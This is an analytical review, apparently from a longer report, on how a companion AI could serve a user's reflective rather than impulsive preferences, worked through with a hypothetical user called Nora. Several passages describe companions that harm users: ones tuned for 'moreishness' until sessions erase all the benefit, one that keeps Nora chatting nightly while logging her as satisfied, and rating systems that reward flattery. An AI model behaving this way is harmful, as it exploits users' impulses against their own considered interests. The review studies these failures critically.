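David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* quotes, asks why anyone should idealise preferences. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if things are good for Nora because she prefers them, it is unclear what correcting her preferences would achieve. A developer can avoid this problem by using idealised preferences to estimate what is good for her, not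 to define it, a distinction that crazy88 and the co-author also draw. The developer must then explain what makes something good for her.

### How far to extrapolate

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar idea as a goal for a very powerful AI acting for all of humanity. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. He extends volition to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The last condition involves what Frankfurt calls second-order desires.

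Several of Yudkowsky's terms are useful for a single user. "Spread" is uncertainty about what the extrapolated person would want. "Muddle" is contradiction in what she wants. For example, Nora would resent a reminder at eleven and also resent not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her as she is now. Nora would change her mind at once if someone told her that her sister was not angry, so the distance is short. The distance is much longer for the conclusion that she should move back to her home town.

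Extrapolating a user's preferences too far may produce the preferences of a different person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about the fate of patterns in a mathematical game. If education turned the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, the scientist's wishes would be a poor guide to helping the hunter-gatherer.

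Yudkowsky holds that people helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not apply this limit to a superintelligence, but it suits a companion AI, since a company usually knows a user less well than her friends do and has money at stake in the answer. Yudkowsky also holds that a distant self's warning should carry more weight than its positive advice. On that principle, a companion would need less evidence to warn Nora against a large purchase at midnight than to recommend a new way of spending her evenings.

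In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky also answers Sobel. He denies that living a life makes someone the right judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but that would be no reason to give him any. He would rather judge his possible futures by his present values. This standard protects Nora from a companion that counts her eventual dependence as approval, but it could also discount things she can only learn to value by trying them.

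### Is the calm self the true self?

A developer could avoid much of this by treating Nora's calm preferences as her real ones and her loneliness as interference. Economists often reason similarly when people choose inconsistently. In what is called preference purification, they treat some choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

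In one thought experiment, Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is an imagined version of Joe who has the same feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. If all the facts about health and pleasure don't settle whether cake or fruit is better, SuperReasoner feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent item, and makes no error of reasoning by following it. Removing every error from Joe's thinking may therefore leave a preference that still changes with the display.

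Infante and colleagues make the same point about the snack experiment in Amsterdam. The time of day when someone chooses is not a good reason to want a different snack next week, so the workers' choices do look irrational, but that doesn't settle whether an apple or a Mars bar is the rational choice. Nora's Sunday plan and her midnight wish are likewise inconsistent, which doesn't show which one is wrong. The developer also can't assume that Nora could run her life by slow, deliberate thinking alone. That kind of thinking evolved later than fast, automatic thinking, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect it to work independently.

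They allow exceptions. Customers who overpay for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing are clearly making a mistake. They also accept that a two-system model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. If Nora sets a limit every Sunday, breaks it every Tuesday and regrets it every Wednesday, she is more like those drug users than like Joe.

Defenders of purification say they don't need an inner agent. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. A developer could then point out a conflict among Nora's wants without imagining a flawless Nora inside her. But coherence alone doesn't determine which want should take priority, because she could also restore coherence by dropping the plan.

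Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest description, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment by location has to give every jobseeker one home address, although some have two and some have none. This makes the model usable but doesn't reveal anything about the jobseeker. A developer could likewise defend following the plans users make when calm as a workable simplification.

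The stable preference avoids choosing a true self. It resembles a rule by Bernheim and Rangel, which Infante and colleagues describe, for people whose choices vary with circumstances that ought not to matter. Applied to Nora's states, the rule is:

x ≻* y only if x ≻ₛ y in every state s

Here x ≻ₛ y means that Nora prefers x to y in state s, and x ≻* y means that the objective ranks x above y. Nora prefers getting back in touch with her sister to letting things drift whether she is calm or lonely, so the objective ranks getting back in touch higher. She ranks bed above chat in one state and below it in the other, so the objective does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel propose filling some of these gaps by discarding choices that people made when they could not process information properly or carry out their intentions. But if the developer discards everything Nora wanted while lonely, only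 her calm preferences remain, and the developer is again assuming that her calm self is the true one.

### When the calm judgement is wrong

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly goes further and argues that a person can be more rational for acting against her own better judgement, which is called akrasia. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes the central claim from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. The judgement may itself be badly irrational, and following it would then be the worse failure. *Acting Rationally* (2019) retells her example of Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who feels dissatisfied and unmotivated but judges that she should continue. If those feelings respond to good reasons that her deliberation has missed, it may be more rational for Emily to leave on impulse than to follow her judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Jones and Tappolet among other writers who stress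 the role emotions can play in such cases.

Nora could be in Emily's position. She might make her Sunday plan after lunch with friends, when late-night chatting seems like idleness, and overlook that on weekdays she talks to nobody after work. This mistake is a cold-to-hot empathy gap, and her plan would be based on it.

Whether Nora's calm or lonely judgement is the safer guide depends on how far each is from the truth. In the earlier example, an hour of chat is worth 5 by her calm estimate, 6 in fact when she is lonely, and 9 judging by how she then acts. If the harm from tomorrow's tiredness is 5.5, her calm plan to stop is a mistake, because the hour would do her more good than harm. If the harm is 7, as before, staying is the mistake. Calm Nora errs when the harm is between 5 and 6, and lonely Nora errs when it is between 6 and 9. Her calm judgement is safer here only because she overestimates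 the chat's value when lonely by more than she underestimates it when calm. The reverse could be true of someone who badly underrates her own isolation.

Arpaly's argument still doesn't justify designing a companion to follow users' impulses. *Acting Rationally* notes that she denies advising anyone to act against their best judgement. A person who took such advice would have changed her judgement. A companion also can't easily tell an insight from a craving at midnight. But the argument does undermine treating the Sunday plan as final. On Wednesday, Nora could reread what she wrote at midnight and weigh it against the plan, so that her reflection includes what she learned from being lonely.

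### Reflective preference and wellbeing

Railton meant his informed adviser to explain what is good for a person, so aiming at her fully informed preferences would be almost the same as aiming at her wellbeing. Daniel Hausman, whose 2012 book Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguishes the two. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of options after considering everything she thinks relevant. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence about wellbeing, since most people have reasonable beliefs about what will benefit them. But he denies that satisfying even an informed and rational preference constitutes wellbeing, because people sometimes knowingly choose against their own interests.

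Nora might call her sister out of duty and, on reflection, want to keep doing so even though the calls leave her worse off. A companion AI whose objective was to maximise her questionnaire score would steer her away from the calls. Making it better at raising her score would move her further from what she wants on reflection.

A score also depends on how the developer obtains it. Infante and colleagues cite work on "focusing illusions", in which people rating their lives as a whole give too much weight to whatever has their attention. If Nora answers a question about her sister just before rating her life, her sister will probably count for more in the rating. Kirk and colleagues propose basic psychological needs as a framework for weighing a user's immediate wellbeing against her long-term wellbeing. Their framework is broader than a mood score, but someone still has to decide which needs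 count and how to measure them.

Wellbeing measures are valuable because they can detect problems that a user's preferences don't reflect. A user may sincerely endorse a companion, perhaps because it has shaped what she endorses, even while she sleeps badly and loses touch with her friends. A falling wellbeing score gives the developer a reason to investigate even when the user has no complaints.

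### Whether to favour reflection at all

Some people don't want to live by plans and think the best evenings are unplanned. An objective that gives priority to their second thoughts favours a way of life they have rejected. Economists who try to correct people's choices face a related difficulty. Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's work, asks how they can measure the welfare of people who choose inconsistently and still keep to an anti-paternalist ideal. Sugden's approach respects people's opportunities to choose without looking for the preferences behind their choices. Infante and colleagues add that people who know their choices change with context may still want others to respect those choices. Nora could say that she knows she is different at midnight and wants the companion to serve her then too.

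An objective that follows every impulse isn't neutral either, because it gives Nora's plans no weight. An objective that follows her reflective preferences at least lets her decide how much reflection she wants. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a similar condition, that a person's volition should draw only on desires she would want it to draw on. Nora might tell the companion to treat eleven o'clock as a firm limit on work nights and ignore it on Saturdays.

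The objection still applies, because the developer has to choose when to ask her, and she may answer differently on Sunday afternoon than on Saturday night. The developer can reduce the problem by asking her under different conditions and making her answer easy to change. Choosing which preferences to serve doesn't settle whether the companion should ever refuse something she asks for at midnight.

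### What each target requires and risks

| Target | Information required | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Advance plan | What she wants, when and in what state she decided it, and any later changes | Holding her to a plan that overlooked a need or that events have overtaken |
| Later endorsement | Her calm judgement afterwards, with a fair memory of the evening and some knowledge of its effects | Accepting a faulty memory, a rationalisation or approval that the companion produced |
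| Informed preference | Facts about her life that she may not know, and a model of how she would respond to them | Passing off the developer's opinion as hers |
| Stable preference | Her answers to the same question in several states | Giving no guidance where her states conflict, or mistaking constant loneliness for calm |
| Measured wellbeing | Repeated measurements, and a comparison that shows what the companion caused | Raising the score at the expense of something she values more |

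These kinds of information also arrive at different times. At eleven on Tuesday, the companion can have Nora's plan and perhaps a record of what she has wanted in other moods. She won't judge the evening until Wednesday at the earliest, and any effect on her wellbeing may take weeks to show. The companion may never learn the fact that would change her mind most, that her sister isn't angry, unless Nora makes the call. A developer who aims at her reflective preference therefore has to have the companion act on the plan provisionally and use her later judgements to correct how it treats the next plan.

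## What a user's behaviour can and cannot reveal

A company has to ask Nora for her plans and her later judgements, but its logs already record every message she sends and every time she opens or closes the app. If the company could work out her reflective preferences from these logs, it would have evidence about every user at almost no extra cost. Most research on whether this is possible concerns social media feeds, video sites and simulated agents, so applying the findings to companions is an inference.

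### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a platform whose designers want to make users happy but can see only how users behave. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

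In their model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time. For Nora, an item could be one message and its reply. Two selves share control of her session. The reflective self gets value v from each item for as long as it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it loses interest, and further items are worth nothing to it. With every item, Nora also gives up W, the value of what she could have done with the time instead, such as sleeping.

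Nora's impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of her. With probability p, the item hooks it and she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise, her reflective self chooses whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

A session therefore has a wanted part followed by an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. If q is 0.8, the reflective self has a one in five chance of losing interest after each item, so the average is five items. Each of these items is worth v − W after subtracting the value of her time, so the wanted part is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

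The tail begins once the reflective self has had enough, and it ends at the first item that fails to hook her. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, so the expected number is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each extra item costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts together gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

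expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Nora's reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows how sessions usually turn out. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without showing, that only the reflective self's gains and losses count as the user's utility. This assumption is open to the previous section's objections to treating the calm self as the true one. In a version of their model where interest fades gradually instead of ending at once, the user behaved in much the same way.

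### From ten to zero

Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, and the developer makes the companion steadily more moreish without changing anything else.

| p | Wanted items | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The part of the session she wants is the same in the first four rows, with five items each worth 2 after subtracting the value of her time. Only the tail grows, and at p = 10/11 the time it takes up cancels everything she gained. Beyond that point she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility.

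A developer running A/B tests would see the user's sessions triple in length before the user deleted the app. Anyone who took longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction would find this hard to explain. It fits the familiar case of a heavy user who announces that she is leaving for good.

### Why session length can't settle the matter

Now suppose the companion isn't moreish at all (p = 0), and the developer improves it so that it holds Nora's real interest for longer. If q rises from 0.8 to 13/14, sessions last 14 items on average, and her utility is 2 × 14 = 28. The moreish companion with p = 0.9 produced the same average session length in the logs, but a utility of 1.

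Some improvements don't change session length at all, because its formula doesn't include v. If each exchange becomes worth 4 to Nora instead of 3, her utility at p = 0 rises from 10 to 15, but her sessions still last five items.

Longer sessions can also be worse for a user who never acts on impulse. Suppose the companion takes ten exchanges to help Nora write her opening sentence to her sister, when five would do. The same total benefit is then worth 1.5 per exchange instead of 3. With p still at 0, the session doubles in length and her utility falls from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising session length can go wrong only if the content that produces the longest sessions is either more moreish than the content that is best for the user, or both slower to satisfy her and worth less per item.

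What hooks people is often also what they enjoy, so making a companion as dull as possible isn't the answer either. Suppose that jokes and warmth raise p and v together, so that v = 3 + p. Nora's utility then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p is about 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.94 and sessions last nearly 20 items. Removing the jokes would therefore leave her slightly worse off, while maximising session length would take away all the benefit she gets.

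### A companion that learns and remembers

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that all items come from the same distribution, that the platform doesn't update them as it goes, and that the user stays the same. A companion breaks all three assumptions. The paper names habit formation as something that future models should include.

The companion's replies depend on what Nora has just written, so its moreishness, p, can change during a session. In the model, moreishness only does harm once the reflective self has had enough. A companion that is unremarkable all evening, but has a 0.9 chance of keeping her chatting each time she tries to say goodnight, would harm her as much as one with a p of 0.9 throughout. A developer who averaged p over the whole session would miss this.

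Memory can raise v, since the companion is more useful if Nora doesn't have to repeat the story about the sister. But months of use could also lower W, the value of her time elsewhere, if she sees less of her friends. Suppose W falls from 1 to 0.5 while v = 3, q = 0.8 and p = 0.9. Her utility from a session rises from 1 to 8, and the session length above which she quits rises from 15 items to 30. In the model, she gains more from the companion because the rest of her life has become worse. To avoid this, a developer would have to let W depend on past use and evaluate Nora's whole week rather than one session.

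The user in the model also forecasts her own sessions correctly, so she leaves as soon as they stop being worthwhile. Because of the hot-cold empathy gap, a real user could keep opening the app for months after her expected utility has fallen below zero, so even the warning the model predicts, her departure, might come late.

### Inferring goals from biased choices

Another approach is to account for the user's weaknesses when inferring their preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers a person's goals from their actions. It usually assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. Under that assumption, if someone smokes every day but wishes she didn't, the method infers that she wants to smoke.

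*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people's mistakes as systematic rather than random. It simulates a person walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut chain. The walker discounts a reward at delay d by the factor 1/(1 + kd), which makes nearby doughnuts especially tempting. A naive walker doesn't expect to be tempted, so she takes the short route to the café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

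The program takes many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and randomness, and calculates how probable each one makes the observed route. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the trip to the café to noise. The detour explains the difference, because a person has little reason to walk further to avoid a shop that doesn't tempt her.

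Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the same three trips, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The experiment compares the method's inferences with people's guesses about an invented walker, so it can't show that the method recovers anyone's real preferences. In another experiment, participants didn't know whether the walker was well informed, and they explained her route by temptation less often than by a false belief, such as thinking that the noodle shop was open, or by simply liking one branch more than another.

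The most informative events in Nora's logs may therefore be the times she restricts the companion. She might mute its notifications, set a bedtime lock, or delete the app on Sunday and reinstall it on Tuesday. Each of these takes some effort and makes most sense if she expects to be tempted and would rather not give in. A long session at midnight is much weaker evidence of what she wants on reflection. Even a restriction can have other explanations, though. For example, she may have muted the notifications because they woke her flatmate.

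Even a correct model of a user's bias doesn't guarantee that her behaviour will reveal what she prefers. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with someone who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefit, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. She divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

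Her best course of action is no longer clear, because how she ranks her options depends on when she ranks them. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in this way, even unlimited data on their behaviour generally leaves too many possible goals open to identify the right course of action. Evans and colleagues get an answer because their program starts with a limited set of possible walkers and an estimate of how likely each one is.

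### Return visits as evidence

Leaving a session in the middle takes self-control, but opening the app again next week looks more like a decision. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, base a method on this difference. They propose that a session which only satisfied an impulse makes the user likelier to return for a short time, while a session that was useful to her has a longer effect. Their formula for how often she opens the app at a given moment is:

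visit rate = base rate + the sum over past sessions of (A·f·e^(−fs) + B·g·e^(−gs))

Here, s is the time since a past session. A is the number of extra visits that the session's moreishness will eventually cause, and B is the number that its usefulness will cause. These effects fade at rates f and g, respectively, where f is larger than g.

Suppose time is measured in days, f = 4 and g = 1, and one of Nora's sessions has A = B = 0.25. Just after the session, moreishness adds 1 to her visit rate and usefulness adds 0.25. A day later, moreishness adds about 0.02 and usefulness about 0.09. Because the effect of moreishness fades faster, a developer with enough sessions of different kinds could estimate both effects from the timing of her visits and then favour the kinds of session with a high B.

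Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible in their model under certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different rates, the developer must already have a numerical description of each item, the sessions must be varied enough, and what the user sees must not depend on when she visited before. When they set the two rates equal in a simulation, the estimates of the user's impulsive and reflective tastes became very poor. When the rates differed enough, the method found the items with the highest utility. Ranking items by engagement lost almost half of that utility once the user's two kinds of taste diverged even slightly.

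Agarwal and colleagues generated all the data from their own model, so these tests show that the calculation works if the theory is true. The experiment on fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app three times a day would need more than 900 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help only if those users were in fact similar.

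The theory is less plausible for companions than for news or videos. What a companion with a memory says depends partly on when Nora last visited, which breaks one of the theory's conditions. More seriously, Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, in which a person may keep returning whatever her sessions are like. A user who is attached to a companion, or who has few other people to talk to, could return every night for a year with no benefit. The method would count this lasting effect as usefulness. Denton and colleagues raised the same problem with using retention as a training target.

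A gap between visits is also hard to interpret. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines with extended use. If a user stays away for a week, her last session may have been poor, she may have had enough for now, or she may have called her sister instead.

### How far ahead a user must plan to steer an algorithm

So far Nora has behaved as if nobody were learning from her. If she knows the companion adapts to her, she can try to train it by leaving conversations she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what this takes. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and the impulsive self decides how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises total engagement and infers the user's type from her choices.

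One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode keeps people talking but delays their progress. Suppose that Nora gets a benefit of 8 from a reassuring conversation and 10 from rehearsing a call to her sister, and that reassurance keeps her talking for twice as long. The companion offers reassurance by default because many other users benefit more from it. If she accepts, she gets 8 now and 8 each time after that. If she closes the app, she gets nothing now, but the companion learns that rehearsal helps her more and offers it from then on.

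Let g be the weight she gives to each next conversation relative to the one before it. Accepting is worth 8/(1 − g) and refusing is worth 10g/(1 − g), so refusing is better only if g is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − g), which here must be longer than five conversations. The general condition is:

horizon > r(good) / (r(good) − r(tempting))

Here r is the value the user gets from each kind of conversation. If reassurance were worth 9.5 to Nora instead of 8, she would have to plan more than 20 conversations ahead to steer the algorithm. The condition applies when other users' tastes outweigh hers in the algorithm's default. If enough people share her preference, even a short-sighted user can steer the algorithm.

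Users who plan less far ahead accept whatever the algorithm offers, so their records look the same as those of people who really prefer reassurance. Users with a strong present bias are the most likely to be in this group, and they also have the most to gain from a companion that follows their reflective preferences. An algorithm that learned only from their choices would classify them as already well served.

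Steering is easier when users can send a small, deliberate signal. Shirali adds a button that takes a little effort to press and gives the user nothing directly. If pressing it subtracts 1 from the value Nora gets, the horizon she needs falls from 5 conversations to 3.5, because she can show what she wants without giving up the whole conversation. These figures depend on the generous assumptions that users know what each kind of conversation is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. For example, a user who hasn't yet tried rehearsing the call can't know that it is worth 10.

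### The same behaviour from different goals

All these methods assume something about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why such an assumption is necessary. They describe a person as a reward (what she wants) paired with a planner (how she turns wants into actions, including her biases). An observer sees only the resulting actions, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

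Suppose Nora does only two things. On Sunday she asks for a reminder at eleven, and on Tuesday she ignores it and keeps chatting. At least four pairs fit both actions perfectly.

| What she wants | How she decides | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To stop at eleven | Plans well when calm, gives in when lonely | Helping her stop |
| To ask for reminders and then ignore them | Always does what she wants | Letting her do both |
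| Never to ask for reminders, and to stop at eleven | Always does the opposite of what she wants | Talking her out of the reminder and ending the chat |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine whatever she wants | Nothing makes any difference |

The last three pairs look absurd, but more observation would not eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It also covers what she says, if speech counts as an action. When Nora reports on Wednesday that she regrets staying up, her report is, under the third pair, one more thing she does against her wishes. A developer who believes her is assuming that calm statements are usually sincere and reasonably accurate, which is sensible but doesn't come from the data.

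When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often use Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that the rule favours the wrong ones. Once the user's behaviour is known, the second pair needs only a very short program, because it assumes only that she wants whatever she does. The first pair needs a longer one, because it has to specify when she gives in, how strongly and to what.

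Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a reasonable account of what someone wants from its exact opposite. The proofs cover the absurd pairs and the reversal, and assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and support this with examples of intricate human biases.

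The practical danger is that a companion will make large errors with confidence. It follows from an earlier theorem that, whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the user's behaviour makes the helper's choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake available. A companion that acted on the second pair when the first was true would keep Nora up every night and record that it had satisfied her.

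### Assumptions and data that narrow the choice

People judge one another's wishes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. A developer also has to supply some of these assumptions, so it helps to ask which are modest enough to accept and what data would add once they are accepted.

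Experiments can reveal more than passive records. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into the stream, assuming that a break gives control back to the reflective self. Take the two companions from earlier that both produced sessions of 14 items, one moreish and one absorbing. Suppose one item in ten becomes a break, which has no value, never hooks anyone and leaves the user's interest intact. In the model, the moreish companion's sessions shrink to about 10 items, and Nora's utility rises from 1 to about 5. The absorbing companion's sessions last about 16 items, counting the breaks, and her utility falls from 28 to about 26. Adding breaks therefore distinguishes two companions that session length alone could not tell apart. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this conclusion depends on the designer's understanding of what a break does, which can't be learned from the data.

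If sessions grow longer while fewer users come back, moreishness is a likely cause, because users who no longer find the sessions worth it have begun to leave. Of Chai's three training labels, the one that lengthened conversations most also did least for retention, which may mean it partly rewarded moreishness.

Some decisions reveal more than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) examines what separate yes-or-no choices, made without knowing all the facts, reveal about how people weigh one kind of mistake against another. Under the paper's conditions, greater uncertainty makes this trade-off easier to identify, even for people who don't decide optimally. A companion could learn in this way how Nora weighs an unwanted reminder against a missed one. The result doesn't extend to long sequences of choices, such as those in a midnight conversation.

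Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help reveal what they want when the decision alone doesn't. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and think her cards are good enough to beat him. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has an even better hand. Her action is the same either way, but an observer who correctly interpreted the steps of her reasoning could tell which she wanted. For Nora, a message such as "I should go, but I can't face the quiet" is better evidence of why she stays than the length of the session.

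Ratings are another source of data, if people rate items more thoughtfully than they choose them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives every item two values for each user, its enrichment (what she really gets from it) and its temptation (its immediate pull). Both affect her choices and ratings, but the paper assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. For example, enrichment might have a weight of 0.4 in Nora's choices and 0.8 in her ratings, with temptation making up the rest.

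| Conversation | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late gossip | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Rehearsing the call | 7 | 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Nora chooses gossip but gives rehearsal the higher rating. A developer who knew the two sets of weights and both scores could solve for enrichment and temptation separately. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the recommender that Anwar and colleagues built on this idea did better than systems that treated users' choices as their preferences. It also did better than systems that recommended only the most enriching items, which users may not choose.

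The method assumes that temptation affects Nora's ratings less than her choices. If it affects both equally, the two scores are identical and the developer learns nothing from having both. Nora can give a thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation she doesn't want to leave, whereas she rates a film after it has ended. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that thumbs-up ratings can favour flattery, so the assumption is safer for a rating she gives the next day.

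## How short-term ratings compare with effects over weeks

A developer who plans to collect Nora's ratings the next day needs to know whether they would differ much from those she gives at midnight. If people who enjoy a companion tonight are also better off next month, a thumbs-up would be an adequate proxy that is easy to collect. Researchers have recently followed users for weeks, compared their ratings with signs of regret, and tested how a pleasing conversation affects a quarrel. Most of them measured attachment, wellbeing or intentions, so their results are only indirect evidence about reflective preference.

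### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can pursue something more while enjoying it less. The severe cases involve drugs or gambling. In milder cases, people spend time on an activity they no longer enjoy much instead of sleeping, exercising or seeing friends.

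Liking and wanting both differ from reflective preference. Nora can enjoy a conversation she later wishes she had skipped, and she can feel drawn to the app on a night she had decided to read. A thumbs-up mostly records liking, while a return visit is closer to a record of wanting, so a developer whose users come back more often can't conclude that they enjoy the companion more.

### A four-week trial of warm and cool companions

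*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to an AI every day.

The researchers needed versions of one model that differed mainly in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They made these with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it processed text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. Written instructions would have been unreliable, because a participant could override them by asking the model to be friendlier or more businesslike.

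A multiplier, λ, set how strongly the model was steered toward relationship-seeking. At λ = +1 the model joked, expressed simulated emotion, confided in the user and claimed to have had its own experiences. At λ = 0 it was the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. When simulated users asked the steered models to change their manner, their relationship-seeking scores moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions.

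For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether the person discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants had one conversation of five to ten minutes with their model every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed to the end.

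Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to them. Comparing one session with a month of sessions therefore gives weaker evidence of cause and effect than comparing doses, which gives strong evidence.

### How the appeal of warmth faded

After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. "Engaging" meant the opposite of boring, so this rating measured participants' opinion of the model rather than how much they used it. The main analysis compared the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cool ones (λ below 0).

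In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from the increase for the cool versions. A one-day test would miss this because participants would not have had time to get used to the cool versions.

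However, participants still found the warm model more engaging on the last day. Its advantage had shrunk, which matters if warmth has side effects. If a developer thought those side effects were as bad as losing 6 points of engagingness, the warm model would be 5 points ahead overall on first-day ratings but 2 points behind on ratings from the twentieth session. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap in engagingness would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but they could equally have levelled off.

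The wording of the question mattered as well as its timing. Participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cool ones (a difference of 0.22 points, well within the margin of error), and this did not change over the month. A developer who asked about helpfulness on the first day would have seen no reason to add warmth.

At first, people who discussed their feelings liked their model 3.9 points more than people who discussed policy did. This advantage also faded, and over the whole month they found it 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group did. Giving the model a memory did not significantly change any of these ratings.

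Ratings peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at the full dose. Several measures of attachment peaked at the same moderate dose. A developer who raised a companion's warmth until ratings stopped improving would therefore end up close to the setting that also made users most attached. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer.

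### Attachment that outlasts enjoyment

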